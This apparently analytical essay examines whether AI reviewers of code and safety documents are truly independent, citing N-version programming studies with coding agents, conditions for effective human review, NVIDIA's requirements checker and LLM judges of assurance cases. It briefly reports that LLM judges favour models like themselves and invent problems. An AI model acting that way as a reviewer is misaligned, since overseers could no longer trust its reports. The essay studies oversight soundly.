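The best-known evidence on shared mistakes comes from programmers rather than reviewers. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program in Pascal without communicating. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if the students' mistakes had been independent.

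Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. The 48 programs that passed the 200 admission tests then ran on a million inputs. More than half never failed, but at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

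Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given circle has a radius of 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs answer that they don't.

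Switching to a different agent system helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both had failures, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems.

Ron and colleagues also combined the programs in groups of three and took the majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, so voting can help even when the programs are not independent. But some groups still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote a correct one.

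Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. The proportion of the gain achieved fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

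Better models may not solve the problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), Goel and colleagues (2025) found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favors models that resemble it.

### Whether an AI reviewer counts as independent

The two 2026 experiments measured mistakes in writing programs, and a model may still notice its own mistake when asked to review the code. In the Bun port, a copy of Claude caught a serious memory error that another copy had written. A shared misreading of the requirement, like the circle mistake, is harder for a second copy to catch.

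Aviation defines independence by who is responsible for the check, not by whether the author and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. The students in the 1986 experiment worked separately, but some of their programs still failed on the same inputs. A company could also buy its author and reviewer models from different suppliers and get less independence than it expects. An AI reviewer should count as independent only for the kinds of fault the company has tested it on, and the test should include faults that the author model has made.

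Human reviewers probably miss different errors than a language model does, because they learned to program in a different way. They can lose this advantage by reading the model's explanation first. A reviewer who starts from a fluent account of why the code is correct is likely to check that account instead of checking whether the code meets the requirement.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

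Human review depends on people remaining able to judge the code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes controlled experiments on learning, which show that AI help can improve people's immediate results while their later performance without help stays flat or gets worse. The outcome depends heavily on how they use the AI. The paper argues that companies' usage data show what people produce with AI, not whether they are learning, and it does not conclude that AI is eroding skills on a large scale.

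Several researchers have studied how AI assistance affects people's skills, including Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, in a 2026 trial on skill formation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles. This research is most relevant to new programmers, who may never acquire the skills that review requires. An engineer with 20 years of experience who stops writing code may lose those skills slowly or hardly at all.

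The review experiments give only weak evidence on whether reviewers get worse at finding flaws after they stop writing code. In 2021, Braz and colleagues found that people were more likely to find a planted flaw if they reviewed code often or thought about vulnerabilities while writing code. How often they programmed made no significant difference, but 96% of them programmed every day, so the study could hardly have detected an effect. A better study would test the same reviewers on planted flaws before they stop writing code and again a few years later.

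At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional increase in output, apparently because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Their judgment of AI-written code may need more checking than that of engineers who write code every day.

### Conditions for effective human review

Ghanem lists seven conditions that a human review must meet to be effective, with a way to measure each.

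| Condition | What it requires | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The reviewer can do the task without AI and practices regularly | Share of planted faults the reviewer finds without help |
| Time | The reviewer has longer than a competent person needs | Typical review time and length of the queue |
| Information | The reviewer can see the evidence, where the work came from and how uncertain the AI is | Missing entries in the records of decisions |
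| Judgment before verdict | The reviewer records an opinion before seeing the AI's | Share of decisions with such a record, and how often the two disagree |
| Vigilance | The reviewer regularly meets planted faults | Share found over time, and how often the reviewer overrules an AI known to make mistakes |
| Organizational independence | The reviewer is outside the team that builds or runs the models | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
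| Authority to stop | The reviewer has a tested way to halt the work in time | Time taken to halt it in a drill |

The paper reports no new experiments, so it does not test these conditions. Earlier research supports some of them. In one study, people relied less on AI when they had to form their own view first. Other conditions are still hypotheses, such as the idea that when the workload is heavy, people catch more faults by auditing a sample thoroughly than by approving every item.

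Planted faults are the most useful item on the list because they measure what reviewers find, not how busy they are. A company could plant 20 faults a month in changes awaiting review and, before release, remove any that reviewers miss. If reviewers found only five, the company would know that its approvals meant little, even if a named person had approved every change. Reviewers would soon learn about the practice and might look harder, which would inflate the score but also improve the reviews.

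### NVIDIA's reviewer for requirements

A company can also give an AI reviewer a limited role and leave the decision to a person. *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes a system at NVIDIA that reads the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles, and checks whether they are correct, complete, consistent and properly broken down into smaller requirements. The system can flag a problem but cannot change the text, and an engineer decides what to do. NVIDIA plans to let AI write such documents only after AI review has proved reliable.

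The car standard ISO 26262 grades tools like this one on two scales. Tool impact (TI) is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into safety-related work or fail to detect one, and TI1 if it could not. Tool error detection (TD) rates confidence that the developer will prevent or notice the tool's mistakes, from TD1 (high) to TD3 (low). Together they determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

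| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. The developer has to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3, for example by validating it or showing that it has worked well in similar use.

NVIDIA classifies its reviewer as TI2 because the tool could miss a faulty requirement. It claims TD1 because of the safeguards in the tool, the limits on how engineers use it and the checks later in development. It therefore expects TCL1. The tool's findings may be used as evidence that the requirements are adequate, but not as the only evidence.

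This is a sensible use of the standard, but the low level depends on people continuing to catch the tool's mistakes. Di Miscio and Saracino list complacency among the risks. If engineers start reading only the requirements that the tool flags, they will miss the ones it should have flagged, and TD1 becomes hard to justify even though the tool hasn't changed. Having engineers record their own findings first would help prevent this.

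NVIDIA tunes the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss faults. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 requirements are faulty, and the tool flags 90% of those and 20% of the sound ones. Engineers would receive 228 warnings, of which 36 are real, and four faulty requirements would get no warning. About five in six warnings would be false, so engineers may start dismissing them quickly. The text of NVIDIA's slides gives no figures for the tool's real accuracy, so it doesn't show how serious this problem is.

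Engineers can also be too suspicious of language models, and those who ignore every warning get no benefit from the tool. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) treats unwarranted rejection of language models as a risk in safety-critical engineering, alongside excessive reliance on them.

### AI reviewers for assurance cases

Developers of critical systems often write an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure, with evidence for each claim. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as reviewers of assurance cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also invented problems and gave advice too general to use. The paper concludes that human reviewers are still needed.

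All four models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones can do. The study's measures would remain a limitation even with newer models. The researchers scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, but a review can do well on all three while missing a flaw that makes the system dangerous. Planting flaws in the arguments, as Braz and colleagues did in code, would be a better test.

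### The argument from volume

Supporters of AI review argue that people can no longer read everything. Yu and colleagues note that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to almost 400 other documents. Citing Graydon and Lehman of NASA, among others, they add that writing and maintaining such a case by hand can take months. A reviewer with that much to read may check the presentation and never get to the argument.

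Di Miscio and Saracino of NVIDIA write that thousands of documents and other items produce tens of millions of pairs to compare, which would take engineers tens of thousands of days. They conclude that automation is necessary. Their estimate is plausible, since 5,000 items make about 12.5 million pairs, and comparing them at one minute each would take about 26,000 eight-hour days.

But most of those pairs are unrelated, and safety standards already require developers to record which requirements, designs and tests belong together. If each of the 5,000 items is related to ten others, there are 25,000 pairs to compare. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 520 working days, so a small team could do it in a year. AI is still useful for finding related items that nobody linked, since a contradiction between them could otherwise go unnoticed for years.

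AI review also creates work. If a tool compared all 12.5 million pairs and flagged 1% of them, engineers would have 125,000 warnings to read. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 1,300 working days, more than twice as long as comparing the related pairs by hand.

The volume of material is a good reason to use AI reviewers, but it isn't evidence that they are accurate. When a tool reports nothing about a pair and no person looks at it, the tool has in effect accepted that pair, even if the company's rules require a human decision. A company that works this way should have people check a random sample of the pairs the tool passed and publish how many faults they find. If the company uses AI to produce documents faster than its engineers can understand them, it can also reduce the volume by producing fewer.
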